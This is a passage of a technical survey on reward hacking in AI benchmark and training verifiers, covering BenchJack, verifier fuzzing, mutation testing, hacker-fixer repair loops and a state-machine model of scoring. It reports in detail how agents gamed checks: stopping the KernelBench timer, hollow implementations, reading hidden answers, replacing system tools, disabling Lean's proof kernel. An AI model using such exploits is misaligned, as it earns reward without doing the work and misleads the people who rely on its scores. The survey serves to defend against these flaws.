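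One exploit left on OSWorld after the first round shows how hard it can be to repair a logic flaw. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to declare failure. At first, an agent could earn the reward by declaring failure immediately. The repair required it to take several other actions first, so BenchJack had the agent wait a few times and then declare failure. This still earned the reward because the verifier did not check for evidence that the agent had tried the task.

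### Did the list make the difference?

Wang and colleagues wrote the eight classes to cover the past incidents they had reviewed, so their check that the classes cover those incidents proves little. BenchJack's success against SWE-bench is also unsurprising, since the `conftest.py` flaw is the paper's motivating example. One version of BenchJack, a file of instructions for existing coding agents, contains sample exploits for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench that closely resemble the ones BenchJack produced. The published results come from another version, whose scanning prompt describes each class in a line or two, although the paper says both versions share the same exploit patterns.

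Other results are harder to dismiss as circular. The incidents cited as the source of the flaw classes did not involve AgentBench, NetArena or FrontierSWE, and BenchJack's exploits of those benchmarks depend on details of each one's code. The exploits it found after each round of repairs are even stronger evidence, because nobody could have already reported exploits of code that had only just been written.

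BenchJack can therefore find flaws beyond those it was built from, but its list of eight classes may still be incomplete. The scan has to assign every flaw to one of those classes, so it could not have revealed a ninth. *BenchShield*, which presents a competing method and shares two authors with BenchJack, reports that BenchJack's scan recovered the full path of exploits that agents had actually used in 23% to 94% of cases, depending on the benchmark. *BenchProbe* is more restricted, since it accepts a new family of exploits only if a published source has already described it.

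It is also unclear how much the list contributed. A capable coding agent may notice without a list that a verifier passes answers to `eval()`, and general knowledge of security might have led it to most of the 219 flaws. For a rough comparison, *every benchmark is broken* reports that the developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had an adversarial agent try to cheat on each task, and that each task also received an average of three hours of human review. BenchJack still exploited every Terminal-Bench task, which might suggest that its list or method helped. However, Wang and colleagues give the number of tasks as 89 in one place and 241 in another, so the two efforts may have tested different versions. BenchJack may also have used a stronger model.

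A proper test of the list would give the same coding agent the same benchmarks, rules and budget, once with the list and once without it. Wang and colleagues report no such experiment. BenchJack has a mode that goes straight to building an exploit, but they publish no results for it. That mode skips the mapping stage as well as the scan, so a comparison with it would not isolate the effect of the list.

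## Fuzzing verifiers before training

BenchJack needs a capable coding agent to study each benchmark's code. A cheaper way to test a verifier is to give it answers known to be wrong and see which ones it accepts. Ray (2026) does this in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* with a fuzzer that produces the answers by rule, without a language model. Unlike workflow fuzzing, which changes the order of steps, this fuzzer changes the content of a single answer.

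### A loose verifier and a strict one

Differential fuzzing sends the same altered input to two programs that should agree and looks for cases where they don't. Ray pairs a loose verifier with a stricter one for the same task:

1. The tester writes a task and its correct answer.
2. The fuzzer alters the answer according to a list of rules. Each rule specifies whether the result is still correct, so every case comes with a value of T.
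3. Both verifiers score the altered answer.
4. The tester inspects the answers that only the loose verifier accepts. Each is a possible exploit, and the rule that produced it points to the missing check.

Suppose an agent must book a meeting for 15:00 on 12 May by returning this call:

`{"tool": "schedule_event", "date": "2026-05-12", "time": "15:00"}`

The loose verifier checks only that the three keys are present. The fuzzer might produce these variants:

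| Alteration | Loose verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| `"time": "03:00"` | Accepts | Rejects (wrong value) |
| `"time": "03:00", "time": "15:00"` | Accepts | Rejects (duplicate key) |
| `"time"` left out | Rejects | Rejects |

Comparing the values with the correct ones would catch the first variant but could miss the second. Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last of two duplicate keys, so the verifier would read 15:00. A calendar service whose parser keeps the first would book the meeting for 03:00. The closest entry in MITRE's catalogue is Interpretation Conflict (CWE-436), in which two programs read the same input differently.

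### What each check removed

Ray planted typical flaws in verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code, then added checks one at a time. Each percentage is the share of wrong answers that a version accepted.

| Answers | Loose verifier | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (120 wrong) | 83% (accepts the first number anywhere) | Final-answer marker 23%, no contradictory answers 23%, exact number 0% |
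| Tool calls (500 wrong) | 87% (checks only for required keys) | Tool name 75%, argument values 37%, no extra keys 25%, no duplicate keys 12%, nothing outside the JSON object 0% |
| Code (100 wrong) | 55% (accepts printed text) | Return values 26%, hidden tests 0%, function name 0%, time limit 0% |

A check that removed no wrong programs may still be needed, because the number it removes depends on when it was added. When Ray added the time limit, the hidden tests had already caught every wrong program, so there were none left for it to remove.

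The sizes of the drops are weak evidence of which checks matter most in practice. For tool calls, the check on argument values removes three-eighths of the cases, and every other check removes almost exactly one-eighth. Ray lists eight kinds of alteration for tool calls, so the percentages probably reflect how many kinds each check covers. A model in training might constantly make just one of these mistakes.

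Ray also measured how many attempts a random search with no access to the verifier's code needed to find an exploit. It needed at most two in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls. But the search drew from a fixed pool of prepared answers. If the draws were independent, about three-quarters of the mathematics pool must have been exploits, so finding one within two attempts is unremarkable.

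In another test, a small learning program chose among answer templates and adjusted its choices based on the reward. With the loose mathematics verifier, it ended with an average reward of 0.97, although the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its answers. This shows how reward can lead a program to learn an exploit, but Ray did not train a language model.

The strict verifiers' perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look. The learning test uses these verifiers as its ground truth, and in the other tests they had to catch only the alterations on Ray's own list. The tool-call and code sets contained no correct answers, so those sets could not show whether the verifiers reject correct answers.

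### Replaying the cases on real validators

Ray ran some of the same cases through three open-source validators. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct value appeared in the text without the final-answer marker that Ray's strict verifier requires, so they might be acceptable if the task asks only for the right number. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers.

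The validator jsonschema, which checks whether JSON data has the required structure, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls. But it could not parse any of them, so the result does not measure its ability to reject bad calls. A wrong argument value does not normally make JSON unreadable, which suggests a problem in how the replay presented the cases. Ray recommends reporting the share of inputs a validator could parse alongside its error rates.

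*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested real mathematics verifiers on a much larger scale, mainly for false rejections. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error and no second verifier was needed. Across four verifiers and 307,420 verdicts, acceptance of these rewrites ranged from 54% to 95%. Two configurations of math-verify disagreed on half of the pairs. In math-verify's default configuration, 93% of the errors involved spaces or punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer.

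Xin also made answers wrong by adding or subtracting one. Three verifiers rejected every such answer. The fourth, a SymPy-based checker, allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected all the wrong answers below 10,000 but accepted all those from 10,000 upward. Tests that used only small numbers would have missed this flaw.

### Mutation testing at realistic scale

Mutation testing is an older form of the same idea. The tester plants small faults in a correct program and counts how many the tests catch. Applied to an environment, it measures how many wrong solutions the verifier would accept, but only for the kinds of faults planted.

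In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested the verifier of KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write programs for graphics processors. The verifier runs each program on five random inputs and compares its output with a reference, allowing small numerical differences. Du and colleagues planted 10,303 faults in correct programs for 188 problems, but scored the verifier only on the 7,384 faults that some valid input could expose, since any verifier would miss an undetectable fault. It missed 16.9% of these overall, including 8.7% of simple arithmetic faults and 78.6% of faults that reduced numerical precision.

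The tolerance explains some of the misses. One problem is to compute a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to one. With 393,216 numbers, the average proportion is about 0.0000025. The verifier accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a program that returns only zeros passes.

Fuzzing with extreme values can make a verifier reject correct programs, because rounding differences between correct programs can exceed the tolerance. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published fuzzing recipe that used extreme values and found that it did this 107 times. Carefully chosen inputs worked better. Two per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of the faults that had not been used to choose them, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs.

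The same work offers some evidence on whether a list of known flaws helps, which the BenchJack audit left open. Du and colleagues asked a language model to write inputs that would expose 1,154 faults missed by the official inputs. With only a general warning that tests may miss subtle bugs, the model exposed 42.9% of them. With a list of fault families and safe ranges for the inputs, it exposed 61.0%, though this comparison somewhat overstates the list's benefit because the model wrote more sets of inputs with the list. With actual examples of the planted faults, it exposed 57.3%, so the general categories were at least as useful as the specific cases.

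Mutation can also find flaws that attackers miss. In a November 2026 revision of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan corrupted the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks by rule, for example by scaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One gave full reward when "not a number" replaced the locations of the optimum, because it checked only each table's length and minimum value. An attacking agent had tried four of these five tasks and earned no reward. The agent was looking for shortcuts, whereas the mutations exposed loose tolerances and fields that the graders never checked.

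### Stronger tests and false rejections

For repository repair, a useful mutant is a plausible but incomplete patch, which is hard to produce with a simple rule. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write such patches for SWE-bench Verified, then to write tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 19.8% (2,184 of 11,041) of leading agents' patches that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The method cost about $5 per task whose tests it improved.

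Manual inspection showed that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference fix that a correct fix doesn't need. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before reporting the scores. Rajan found a worse problem in tests that a language model wrote to block known exploits. Of the tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% rejected the reference fix. Running each new test on the reference fix is an easy way to catch this error.

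Exploits need a similar check. Rajan compared the supposedly wrong patches with the reference fixes and found that three of the 14 tasks thought to accept an incorrect patch accepted only the correct one. This lowers the estimated share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that accept an incorrect patch from 28.6% (14 of 49) to 22.4% (11 of 49). The difference in models' success rates between weakly tested tasks and the others also fell, from 14 percentage points to about 8, which could easily be due to chance.

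### Changes that nobody asked for

A tool-use agent can complete a task and still do something wrong along the way. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, edited correct runs on two benchmarks of everyday and office software. Both verifiers caught every omission and wrong value that left the result incorrect, but they were much less reliable at catching extra changes.

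In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid for a dinner. The tests accepted a run that sent one request twice, because they matched requests to people without counting the requests. In MITRE's terms, this is a failure to enforce a single, unique action (CWE-837). The tests missed a repeated last action in six of the 48 tasks that Abrich tested. An audit for unearned reward would miss the flaw, since the agent has done the work and receives the same reward with or without the duplicate. With a count added, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

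WorkArena uses a script in the web page to record unrequested changes to a form, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the record before the verifier reads it. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, it accepted all 36 valid runs that had filled in an extra field. Keeping the record outside the page fixed this in a test on 12 fields, with no correct run rejected.

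Agents do make such mistakes. Of the 249 published AppWorld baseline runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the same call. All 29 failed the task, so none earned an undeserved pass.

### Mutation tests as an entry requirement

Developers can run these tests automatically whenever they build an environment. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* for 3,000 tasks in which an agent reconstructs a scientific program from examples of its inputs and outputs. They released a task only if its verifier accepted the original program and rejected three cheats that returned outputs copied from the examples. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) used a looser requirement for tasks that span several desktop applications, keeping a task if the checks caught at least half of the planted errors. The checks missed 5,929 errors.

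Such a gate can fail without anyone noticing. According to *GateTruth* (2026), which tests benchmarks for hardware design, an earlier mutation tool produced no faults for many tasks, and those tasks passed because there were no faults for their tests to miss. Faulty programs that do not compile also make a test suite look better than it is, because any suite rejects them, so GateTruth excludes them from the score.

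Even when a gate works, a perfect score covers only the faults on its list. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) describes a mutation test that disables each statement in the verifier that rejects an input, then checks that the verifier's tests notice. This method cannot reveal missing checks because it only disables existing ones, and a verifier with a perfect score still accepted a forged submission.

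### From fuzzing results to training

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm a verifier does in training depends more on whether the model can find and repeat an accepted error than on the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier for arithmetic tasks accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's success rate ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with an accurate verifier. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

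Weak tests, by contrast, did little harm to Zhang's small code models. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger test set and found that about half were wrong. The rest exposed problems in the larger test set or in how it judged them. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points.

Rule-based fuzzing can therefore find flaws before training, but it cannot identify which ones the model will use. Zhang's audit comes closer because it samples answers from the model that is about to be trained. That sample goes out of date as the model changes, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the model's answers at the start and end of training.

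## Automated attack and repair of verifiers on KernelBench and Terminal Bench

A language model told to cheat can study a task and think of new exploits, whereas a fuzzer tries only the alterations on its list. The model also resembles the agent that will later train on the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used such models on agent tasks, first to measure how many verifiers they could fool and then to guide repairs.

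The audit covered 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were told to pass each task without solving it. They could see the task's description but not the verifier's code. A language-model judge classed 75% of the 4,848 rewarded attempts as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. The exploits covered 323 tasks, or 16%. The true share is slightly higher because the 1,968 tasks include 108 duplicates, which the count of 323 excludes.

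Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, published the same 3,632 exploits as a dataset but counted 331 exploitable environments. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an October follow-up by mostly the same team, reports 409. The counts differ most for Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 13, 14 and 47 of its 89 tasks. None of the papers explains the difference, so the safest summary is that the attackers fooled the verifiers of 17% to 22% of the distinct tasks.

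### What the attackers did

Bercovich and colleagues sorted the exploits into 11 categories. An exploit can belong to several, and the last column is an interpretation.

| Category | Exploits | What the agent does | Closest weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passes the tests with no real logic | None; the tests are too weak |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Fabricates the expected output | None; the tests are too weak |
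| Constraint loophole | 849 | Follows the letter of the task but not its intent | None; the tests are too weak |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Reads the answers or the verifier's code | Information exposure (CWE-200) |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaces system tools or libraries | Improper isolation (CWE-653) |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass | None; the tests are too weak |
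| Mutable input tampering | 322 | Changes data that the verifier also uses | Reliance on untrusted input (CWE-807) |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Adds unused code containing the words a check looks for | Partial string comparison (CWE-187) |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulates timers, counters or scores | Reliance on untrusted input (CWE-807) |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakens security but reports compliance | None; the tests are too weak |
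| Deceptive rationalisation | 38 | Presents an exploit as legitimate work | Not a flaw in the verifier |

Hollow implementations make up 62% of the exploits. In one task, the agent had to repair a script that copies disk images, but it replaced the script with a command that gave the original file a second name. The verifier compared the two files byte by byte and awarded full marks because they were identical, though no copy existed.

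The flaw there is an *intent gap*, a difference between what the verifier checks and what the task's author wanted. The verifier worked as written, and the agent crossed no trust boundary. As with the web shop, recognising the flaw requires knowing an unwritten rule, in this case that the copy must be independent of the original.

Developers can also leave the verifier unchanged and cancel the reward for exploits afterwards, as Xiaomi did with its grading model. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* announces a similar judge for the benchmark's public rankings. Such a judge's performance depends on the information it has. In tests by Bercovich and colleagues, a judge set to a 5% false positive rate on honest attempts caught 82% of exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it had only commands and their output.

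### The clock in KernelBench

The graphics-processor programs that models write for KernelBench are called kernels. Besides checking a kernel's output against a reference program, the verifier times both. The score is the speedup:

speedup = reference time / submission time

The version of KernelBench that Zhong and colleagues describe measures time with an ordinary Python function, in the same process as the submitted code. The submission can replace that function so that the measured time is zero, and the verifier then calculates an infinite speedup, even if the kernel is no faster than the reference. The flaw is reliance on untrusted input (CWE-807), because the verifier uses a clock that the submission can change.

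A developer can protect a benchmark's timer by checking it for tampering or moving it to a separate process. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, verifies before and after each run that the timing functions are still the originals. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) times kernels from a process they cannot reach. Neither measure guarantees that the kernel does its work while the timer is running. *CANN Bench* (2026) therefore gives credit for speed only when the evaluator can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel.

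KernelBench's verifier makes other assumptions that agents have broken:

| Assumption | How it fails | Closest weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reference program runs at its normal speed | The submission slows it down, which raises the ratio | Improper isolation (CWE-653) |
| All the work falls within the timed period | Some of it runs where the clock does not look | Improper synchronization (CWE-662) |
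| A kernel that passes the correctness check does the same work when timed | It does the work only for the check | Time of check, time of use (CWE-367) |
| New memory contains nothing useful | It still holds the reference program's answer | Information left in reused memory (CWE-226) |
| Only a real calculation gives a nearly correct answer | The right answer is so close to zero that zeros pass | None; the test is too weak |

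Some checks work even when the exploit is unknown. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing the measured time with the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision, so a time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. This check catches an exploit that stops the clock, but not one that reports a believable time.

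### Hacker, fixer and solver

Zhong and colleagues built a loop in which language models fill three roles. The *hacker* attacks the verifier, the *fixer* repairs it, and the *solver* does the task as intended.

1. **Entry check.** The solver attempts the unmodified task up to four times. If it never passes, the task drops out.
2. **Attack.** The hacker gets up to three attempts per round to earn reward without doing the task. After a failure, it receives a summary of what it tried and why that failed. Suppose that it replaces the clock.
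3. **Repair.** The fixer reads the record of the attack and the verifier's code, then edits the tests or the container's build files. It might add a check that the clock is genuine. It cannot change the task's instructions, and if it decides that the hacker solved the task honestly, it can leave the verifier alone.
4. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task once against the repaired verifier. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and gives the fixer the record of the failure.
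5. **Repeat.** The hacker attacks the new version. The loop ends when all three attempts in a round fail, or after ten rounds of attack.

Xiaomi's hack agent for MiMo used a similar stopping rule. BenchJack also alternated between attack and repair, but its loop had no equivalent of the solver.

Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, played both the hacker and the fixer. Zhong and colleagues gave it two advantages to help its repairs withstand attacks from stronger models.

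One was *verifier access*, which lets the hacker read the verifier's code but not change it. This helped on a KernelBench task where the hacker slowed the reference program to obtain a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers with access found this exploit twice, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro never found it in 49 attempts without access. The loop withdraws access after the eighth round, so the last attacks come from a *blind* hacker, which sees only what an agent would see in training or evaluation.

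The other was a *shared pool of defences*, a code repository to which fixers add repairs that are not specific to one task, and from which the other tasks import them. All KernelBench tasks in the experiment had the same verifier, so without the pool a hundred separate fixers would each have had to invent the same check of the clock. Over 14 rounds, fixers working on 45 tasks made 171 additions. The final verifier for the first task, which is to multiply two square matrices, kept 15 of them, all written for other tasks. These included separate processes for the reference and the submission, unpredictable test inputs and stricter timing.

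### Results against stronger attackers

Zhong and colleagues tested the repaired verifiers with blind attackers that had played no part in the loop. Some received descriptions of known exploits from other teams' reports, and others had to devise their own. The table shows the attack success rate for each kind of attacker and the share of honest attempts that passed.

| Benchmark and model | Test | Before | After |
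|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| | Fresh attacks | 76% | 0% |
| | Honest attempts | 98% | 98% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | Known exploits | 44% | 0% |
| | Fresh attacks | 61% | 0% |
| | Honest attempts | 90% | 92% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| | Fresh attacks | 39% | 17% |
| | Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

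The KernelBench figures are for the matrix task alone and include a later correction to the verifier. An attack counted as a success only if the verifier reported at least a 12x speedup. An exploit that produced a 3x speedup would therefore count as a failure, although it would still raise the reward in training.

The attackers also had no chance to adapt, because Zhong and colleagues collected the KernelBench attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. They reason that a blind attacker would have submitted the same programs anyway. That is true only if the attacker never learns its score, and a model in training does learn its score.

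On Terminal-Bench, the loop ran on 77 tasks and left many exploits open, partly because the benchmarks organise their verifiers differently. KernelBench tasks differ only in the calculation they require, so one good repair protects them all. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests and shares only the standard startup code with the others, so the pool could do less. On KernelBench, repairs made with a blind hacker and no pool still let through 52% of known exploits, and adding the pool cut this to 6%. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers repaired using a blind hacker and the pool let through 56% of known exploits, compared with 52% before any repair. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the repairs added command-line code that the attackers could hijack.

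However, task-specific tests do not explain why so many known exploits survived, because none of the eight depends on the task. Seven replace or interfere with a program that the tests rely on, such as the command shell, and the other leaves a background process running. They work because the tests run in the agent's own container, which also made the repairs to Terminal-Bench fail in the BenchJack audit. The October follow-up confirms that this matters, since it moved the tests out of the container before starting the loop.

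### Separating the verifier first

In the follow-up, a program runs the reference solution in a throwaway container and records which files change. It uses this record to list the outputs that the verifier needs. Only the listed files pass from the agent's container to a new one, where the tests run. The loop then continues for up to 15 rounds, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the fixer on Terminal-Bench. The fixer can shorten the list as well as edit the tests.

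The results below are for the stronger Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The team chose tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, which is why the initial attack success rates are so high.

| Test | Original | Verifier separated | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| Fresh attacks | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Attacks with the verifier's code | 99% | 96% | 63% |
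| Honest attempts | 93% | 94% | 91% |

Separation stopped most known exploits before the fixer changed any tests. When the team ran the loop without separation, 82% of known exploits still worked at the end. Separation did very little against attackers that could read the verifier's code, because they could look for weaknesses in the tests.

After the loop, 63% of informed attacks still succeeded on Terminal-Bench and 81% on KernelBench. An agent in training does not normally see the verifier's code, but after thousands of rewarded attempts it may have learned much of what the verifier accepts, so the blind results are probably too optimistic for training. The team has not yet trained a model on the repaired environments.

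One KernelBench task in the follow-up illustrates displacement. The agent had to average a large block of numbers, and each repair pushed the hacker towards the next weak assumption:

- The hacker altered the stored correct answers, so the fixer stopped those files from being transferred.
- It read the correct answers, so the fixer ran the submission before the verifier had produced them.
- It altered the reference program, so the fixer reduced the submission's privileges.
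- It returned correct results when checked and zeros when timed, so the fixer checked every timed run.
- It calculated the answer once and reused it, so the fixer supplied new numbers for each run.

The next three attacks failed, and the loop marked the task as robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the calculation to the CPU so that a timer measuring only GPU time did not count it.

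### Honest solutions that the repairs rejected

The earlier loop reduced honest passes on Terminal-Bench from 76% to 65%, equivalent to rejecting about one in seven of the honest solutions that used to pass. In one task, the agent had to debug a program that fits a statistical model. The hacker had faked the signal that the fitting was complete, so the fixer added a comparison with the reference solution's intermediate calculations. This blocked the exploit but also rejected honest programs that added a standard penalty for overly complex models, because their intermediate calculations were different. Training with such a verifier would teach the agent to imitate the reference solution.

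On KernelBench, the loop's unedited output was far worse. Zhong and colleagues report unedited results for four rounds, and in three of them, including the last, the verifier rejected every honest solution from both test models. The final verifier had an attack success rate of 0%, but it would have been useless for training.

To save money, the team had used the stored reference solution in place of a language-model solver. Agents are told to compile custom code for the graphics processor, but the reference never does, so it still passed when one repair disabled a Python feature that this compilation needs. Another repair ran each trial in a new thread, a separate line of execution within the program, and broke honest kernels that set up a connection to Nvidia's mathematics library in one trial and reused it in the next.

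In round 11, a fixer tested an honest solution of its own, noticed the compilation problem and corrected it. Honest passes rose to 94% for Gemini and 22% for Opus. But a shared pool spreads mistakes as efficiently as good repairs, and two rounds later honest passes were back at zero because the fixer had imported the faulty repair from the pool again.

The team eventually showed a fixer one rejected honest solution and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed both checks. Honest solutions then passed as often as they had originally, and the final verifier still blocked every held-out attack.

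The follow-up added safeguards against such mistakes. A reviewing model blocks repairs that change what the task requires, the loop replays stored honest solutions, and a new solver attempts the task without seeing the reference. In one case, all 11 stored solutions passed, but the new solver's program failed because it needed a file that the fixer had removed from the list of outputs. The fixer restored the file and kept its other changes. Without any of these safeguards, honest passes on Terminal-Bench fell to 71%, while informed attacks succeeded slightly less often, at 58%.

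The safeguards worked less well on SETA, where honest passes fell by four to eight percentage points, depending on the model. Some loss may be unavoidable with strict checks. *SOL-ExecBench* bans kernels from running work in parallel queues, because agents used extra queues to hide work from the timer. Its developers accept that this rules out some legitimate optimisations.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. The follow-up estimates that model use costs $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, $1.65 per SETA task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some of the judging and preparation.

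### A task that no verifier in the container can check

One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. An agent can skip the overwriting and only delete the file. The file is gone either way, and a program in the container can't inspect the underlying disk to see whether the old contents survive. Zhong and colleagues conclude that no change to the verifier can fix this and that such tasks need different infrastructure.

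The nearest entry in MITRE's catalogue is probably Insufficient Logging (CWE-778), because the environment keeps no trustworthy record of the overwriting. A command log kept outside the agent's reach would help, but it would not prove that the overwriting tool was genuine. A verifier with access to the disk could check the result directly. If neither is practical, the task's author should drop it from training.

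### Penetration testing and regression testing

The hacker's job resembles *penetration testing*, in which a company authorises people to attack its systems and report what they find. Like the hacker, testers may work with or without the source code. As with Xiaomi's hack agent, a clean result shows only that one attacker failed. Zhong and colleagues argue that this limitation matters less when the hacker and the trained model belong to the same generation, because they are likely to think of the same exploits. By that reasoning, developers should repeat the attack whenever they start training a more capable model.

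The solver and the stored solutions do part of the job of *regression testing*, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check that nothing has broken. Software developers normally also keep a test for each fault they have fixed. Neither version of the loop, as published, reruns earlier exploits after a new repair, and the KernelBench results suggest that this step should be added. With the two faulty checks relaxed, the share of Gemini's fresh attacks that got through rose from 2% with the round 2 verifier to 61% with the round 5 verifier.

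Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues come closer to this practice in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. They protected live kernel-writing competitions with fixed rules, hardware limits and a language-model judge, and turned the judge's most confident findings into new fixed rules. The share of submissions identified as exploits fell from 3.45% to 0.37%. There was no control group, so some of that fall could reflect exploits that became harder to detect.

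Terminal-Bench has adopted several of these practices. Its repository uses an early version of the hacker-fixer loop to audit tasks, and version 3.0 of the benchmark runs the agent and the verifier in separate containers. Because the system saves the agent's output files, maintainers can rescore old attempts after repairing a verifier. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate when rescoring is necessary, both for repairs that close an exploit and for those that loosen an overly strict check.

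## A state-machine model of the path from task to reward

Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent and the verifier in separate containers, but agents have still earned passes they did not deserve. One task uses Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The agent submits a patch, and the verifier rebuilds the project from it. One agent's patch disabled the check meant to judge it. In another task, the agent must group messy billing records by customer. The verifier compares the groups with hidden labels, but one agent took its answer from a public code repository that held a copy of them.

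Both submissions passed a verifier that the agent could not tamper with. BenchShield is designed to show where such runs go wrong. It models the scoring process as a state machine, a technique security testers use on online shops and network protocols.

### Six phases and seven conditions

The refund task needed its own state-machine model because its steps were particular to refunds. BenchShield's model describes scoring, which follows the same six phases in every task:

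setup → agent phase → handoff → outcome computation → reward collection → release

The verifier runs during outcome computation, and the framework reads the score during reward collection. Release covers whatever leaves the evaluation afterwards, such as logs and feedback. Release matters more in training than in a benchmark because anything that leaks may help thousands of later attempts.

The model sorts resources by who controls them: the agent, the verifier, or both. Its state records the current phase and what has happened so far, such as which protected files the agent has seen. Six types of event change the state:

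- **Expose(r, a):** resource r becomes visible to actor a.
- **Mutate(r, a):** actor a changes or controls resource r.
- **Handoff(h):** a declared object h passes from the agent to the verifier.
- **Verify(I, v):** the verifier v runs on the inputs I.
- **Reward(s, x):** the framework reads the score x from source s.
- **Release(r, a):** resource r goes out to actor a.

A seventh type, SemanticWitness, attaches a judgement and its evidence to a resource without changing the state. One such judgement is that the billing groups came from the published labels.

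The model sets seven conditions, I1 to I7. The examples below apply them to the date-library task, and the last column is an interpretation.

| Condition | What it requires | A violation | Closest weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1, observation | Protected material stays hidden from the agent | The Git history contains the fix | Information exposure (CWE-538) |
| I2, authority | The agent cannot control what belongs to the verifier | The agent replaces the test runner | Improper isolation (CWE-653) |
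| I3, handoff | Only declared outputs reach the verifier | A `conftest.py` file travels with the patch | Improper input validation (CWE-20) |
| I4, reward provenance | The score comes from the verifier's own output | A background process overwrites the score file | Reliance on untrusted input (CWE-807) |
| I5, failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and unreadable results earn nothing | The tests crash and the attempt passes | Failing open (CWE-636) |
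| I6, release and reset | Nothing protected or left over reaches a later attempt | An old test log is still on disk | Information left for reuse (CWE-226) |
| I7, semantic adequacy | What the verifier accepts is what the author wanted | The tests try one leap year, and the agent hard-codes it | None; this is the intent gap |

In the example of the copied billing answer, I1 is violated when the labels become visible to the agent. The agent then submits a well-formed file of groups and the verifier scores it correctly, so only I7, which checks how the agent arrived at the groups, could still catch the problem.

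The Lean exploit breaks I2 and I3 because the agent controls the checker's settings and submits them inside its patch, the only object it is allowed to submit. I4 holds because the genuine verifier produced the score, so locking down the verifier would not help. The fix has to limit what a patch can change.

Lean has a debugging option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, that skips its kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid. Rute and Böving (2025) included it in a list of known exploits in a discussion among Lean users. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives the option as an example of code that serves only to circumvent the system, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For such proofs it offers comparator, a tool that builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, comparator replays the proof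 through the kernel and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy, so the submission's settings no longer matter. The trusted statement must still mean what its author thinks it means. The manual reserves comparator for high-risk cases such as proof competitions with large rewards, and reinforcement learning on proofs seems to be another.

### What the model checker proves

BenchShield specifies the model in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and the permitted moves between them, and checks it with a program called TLC. TLC starts from the setup state and applies every event the model permits, then does the same from each new state until no new ones appear. If it reaches a state that violates one of the conditions I1 to I6, it prints the sequence of events that led there.

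The developers used TLC for three tests. The first checks that safe configurations never reach a bad state. The second checks that unsafe configurations can reach one, which confirms that the model can represent the flaw. The third checks that at least one honest path leads through the whole process. Without it, a model that permitted nothing would count as safe.

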